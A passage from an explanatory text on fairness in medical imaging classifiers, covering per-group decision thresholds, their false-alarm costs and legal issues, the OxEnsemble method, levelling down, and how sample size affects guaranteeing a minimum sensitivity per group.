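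Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients in group B, 100 of them sick, it finds 17 more cases and adds 67 false alarms, or about four for each extra case. If only 20 of the 1,000 are sick, it finds about three more cases and adds 73 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up scan. A new threshold will also miss its target at a hospital where the shift is different.

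Setting different thresholds by race raises further problems. A patient with a score of 0.9 would count as sick if the record listed group B and healthy if it listed group A. Many records list no race, or only "other". A rule that explicitly treats patients differently by race may also break anti-discrimination law, even when its purpose is equal care. The US health department's retreat from disparate impact probably makes such a rule harder to defend, since it weakens the argument that using a single threshold with unequal results is itself unlawful.

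Lotter's separate thresholds for each X-ray view avoid these problems because the view is a property of the image, not the patient, but they closed only part of the gap. Thresholds by age are probably less contentious than thresholds by race, and age is usually recorded.

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) raise two practical objections to group thresholds: images do not come with group labels, and setting a reliable threshold requires holding out more patients from each group than small datasets allow. They instead train several classifiers on one shared encoder. Each classifier also estimates the patient's group from the image and uses that estimate to adjust its diagnosis, so no group label is needed at the time of diagnosis. Each classifier uses a different part of the data for this correction, and a majority vote determines the final diagnosis.

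### Levelling down

Suppose a model detects 85% of disease in men and 70% in women. A correction that lowers the figure for men to 70% removes the gap, but it helps no women, and the model now misses 15 more of every 100 sick men. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the extreme case, a model that called everyone healthy would have no gap because it would detect no disease in either group. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that image models usually close gaps by levelling down, and that some corrections make results worse for both groups.

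Studies need to report each group's result alongside the gap between groups. In the FairGen study, the standard generator gave an AUROC on chest X-rays of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. With FairGen, the AUROC for men rose to 0.74, and Li and colleagues attribute the narrower gap mainly to this gain.

Zong and colleagues argue that the right goal depends on how the model is used. When patients compete for a limited number of intensive-care beds, an advantage for one group is a loss for another, so equality between groups matters. Diagnosing one patient takes nothing from another, so for diagnosis they favour choosing the model that does best for its worst-off group, even if a gap between groups remains.

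Rystrøm and colleagues also prefer setting a minimum sensitivity for every group rather than requiring equal sensitivity. Their method takes a majority vote of several classifiers, each of which has to meet the minimum. The vote should also meet it if the classifiers are right often enough. With three classifiers that make independent errors, voting raises a sensitivity of 70% to 78% but lowers one of 40% to 35%. Classifiers that share an encoder will tend to make the same errors, so the real gain is probably smaller. On three medical image datasets, the method gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than the alternatives tested.

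Small groups make even a minimum hard to guarantee. To be 95% confident that a group's sensitivity will reach *k* in a new test, a developer needs a validation sensitivity of about

*k* + 1.645 × √[*k*(1 − *k*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)]

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sick patients from the group in the validation and test data. For a minimum of 80%, this is 84% with 500 sick patients in each set and 93% with 50. A developer with few patients from a group therefore has to aim for a much higher sensitivity in that group, and accept more false alarms, to promise it the same minimum.
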